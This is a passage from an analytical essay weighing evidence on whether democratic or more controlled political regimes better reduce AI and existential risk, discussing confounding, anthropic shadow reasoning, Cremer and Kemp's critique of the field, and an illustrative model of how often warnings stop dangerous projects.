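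Bostrom's reply is a good reason to plan ahead, but a weaker reason to put one authority in charge of the plan. If nobody has experience of a danger, neither does the central planner, and the people with relevant knowledge may be even harder to identify in advance. It makes more sense to begin with reversible precautions, such as a temporary limit on training, than with irreversible ones, such as a permanent global police force.

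### Why regimes are hard to compare

Evidence would be better than deduction, but it can't simply replace it. One reason is that, as Tudor notes, democracies aren't randomly distributed around the world, so some factor that nobody has measured might explain why they do better. Researchers can't assign constitutions to countries at random, as they can assign drugs to patients.

Causation also runs in both directions. Tudor reports that democracies provide more years of schooling, and that education makes democracy more likely to emerge and last. In three-quarters of the countries that became democratic, most people already had access to primary education. Denmark is rich, trusting, well governed and democratic, and each of these probably helped produce the others.

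Statistical adjustment can make an estimate worse if the researcher is wrong about what causes what. Suppose democracy saves lives in epidemics only by making people trust their government more. A researcher who compares only countries with equal trust will find that democracy makes no difference, because she has excluded the effect she wanted to measure. But if trust came first and led to democracy, she has to adjust for trust, or she will credit democracy with lives that trust saved. She has to decide which came first before she analyses the data, so she still needs some deduction.

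Korea is about as close as history comes to a controlled experiment, because foreign armies divided one people into two states in 1945. South Korea is now far richer than the North, and its developers build advanced AI. But South Korea was a dictatorship for most of the time it was growing rich, and became a democracy only in 1987. The comparison therefore shows the harm done by one isolated totalitarian state more clearly than it shows any benefit of elections.

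Researchers can make progress when they have data from enough countries and years. Tudor found 15 large studies of democracy and economic growth from the past decade, of which 13 found a clearly positive effect and two found one only under certain conditions or through indirect channels. But the pattern varies by region. Autocracies grew faster than democracies in the Middle East between 1983 and 2012, while democracies grew faster in South Asia between 1990 and 2018. Results can also differ between similar tasks. Tudor reports that democracies have lower infant mortality but no advantage in vaccinating children, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the disaster studies to AI.

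For AI, there are far too few countries to compare. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of a serious AI disaster under one kind of regime and a 10% chance under another. Even with ten countries of each kind, the safer kind would have a 38% chance of suffering at least as many disasters as the other. In reality, most of the leading developers are in two countries.

### The disasters nobody could record

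Extinction is even harder to study, because no one survives to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people who rely on past frequencies will systematically underestimate the risk of any catastrophe that destroys its observers.

Suppose 1,000 planets each have a 50% chance of a giant asteroid impact, and intelligent life survives or later develops on all the planets that escape but only 10% of those that are hit. About 500 planets escape, and about 50 of the other 500 end up with intelligent life. Of the 550 planets with intelligent life, only 50, or 9%, have an impact in their history. Scientists on those 550 planets would think that impacts were about five and a half times rarer than they really are.

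An earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), applies similar reasoning to the asteroid impact that helped kill the dinosaurs. A much smaller asteroid might have left the dinosaurs dominant, and a much larger one might have killed the mammals too. Only a narrow range of sizes would have led to people who could study the impact.

The problem affects any attempt to judge political systems by their survival. Suppose an international order like the Cold War's carried either a 30% or a 3% chance of a war that ended humanity, and nobody knows which. In both cases, survivors would look back on a history without such a war.

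Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* disputes the claim that the shadow biases our estimates. One way to see the objection is that survival was more likely under the safer order. If people thought before the Cold War that they were equally likely to live under the safer or the more dangerous order, those who survived should raise the chance of the safer one to 58%. Their survival is therefore weak evidence of safety. Philosophers still disagree about how to treat evidence that one couldn't have failed to see, but on either view we can learn little from a single Cold War about which political arrangements prevent extinction.

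Scientists can sometimes avoid this bias. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* does so in setting an upper limit on how often cosmic disasters occur. If such disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the destruction had gone far. Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that these disasters are rare. We have no comparable evidence about AI, because we know of no other planet where it has been built.

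### Whose assumptions?

If the evidence is this thin, a lot depends on what researchers assume. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021), who themselves worked at existential risk research centres in Oxford and Cambridge, argue that the field has relied on the assumptions of a small and unusual group. They identify three beliefs behind its most influential work: that technology should create beings with better lives than ours, that the right action is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, and that effects on the far future often matter most. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes the second belief.

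Whether a slow, conformist society counts as a success can depend on these beliefs. Cremer and Kemp point out that under Bostrom's early definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe. Many people would call that a good outcome, so they could agree with Bostrom on every fact about such a society and still disagree about whether it had avoided existential catastrophe.

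Cremer and Kemp also warn that the field may recommend solutions that are themselves dangerous. They use the phrase "Stomp Reflex" for governments' habit of responding to a threat by extending their own authority. For example, the United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and it let one person order a nuclear strike because of the danger of sudden nuclear war. An aspiring autocrat could similarly use Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance to extend their power. Cremer and Kemp think researchers give up too easily on banning dangerous technologies. They cite the 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have discouraged further research.

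Some supporters of existential risk research have replied that much current work on the far future doesn't rely on the three beliefs. *Remarks about longtermism inspired by Torres's Against* similarly argues that a related essay by the philosopher Phil Torres confuses technological utopianism with concern for future generations in general. These replies seem right about extinction, because someone who cares only about people alive today still has an excellent reason to prevent an AI from killing them all.

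*Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, also a reply to Torres, objects to reading philosophy papers as direct advice. That defence is weaker for Bostrom's surveillance paper because, as Cremer and Kemp note, it appeared in a policy journal with a list of policy implications, although Bostrom left open whether anyone should adopt them.

Cremer and Kemp want citizens to deliberate about which risks are worth taking. Critics answered that future generations can't attend, and that an assembly might cut spending on AI safety because its members found the danger strange. Defenders pointed out that citizens' assemblies on climate change work alongside scientists and don't replace them. Although Cremer and Kemp criticize first-principles reasoning, their case for democracy partly depends on it. They cite a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page that diverse groups can solve problems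 better than groups of the best individual performers. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the result is trivial and has little bearing on real groups. Cremer and Kemp's own assumptions therefore deserve the same scrutiny as those they criticize.

### Finding what the answer depends on

We can rarely deduce which regime is safer, but we can deduce which facts would make one safer than the other. Suppose there is a 40% chance that someone in an open society starts a disastrous project, and warnings stop 80% of such projects in time. The risk of disaster is then 40% × 20%, or 8%. Also suppose that a strict society halves the chance that anyone starts one, to 20%, but its engineers are more afraid to speak up.

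| Share of disastrous projects that warnings stop in the strict society | Risk in the strict society | Risk in the open society |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 8% |
| 65% | 7% | 8% |
| 60% | 8% | 8% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% |

Halving the number of reckless projects is worthwhile unless the share of them that go ahead despite warnings more than doubles. This holds whether the initial chance of a disastrous project is 40% or 4%, so people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on this condition.

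The numbers are invented, but the condition is useful because it replaces a vague argument about freedom and order with a question about how often warnings get through. The table may be missing a term, because the strict society's rivals might respond by racing faster or its ruler might use the AI to stay in power. Someone who lives under such a government may notice the omission sooner than the person who wrote the model.
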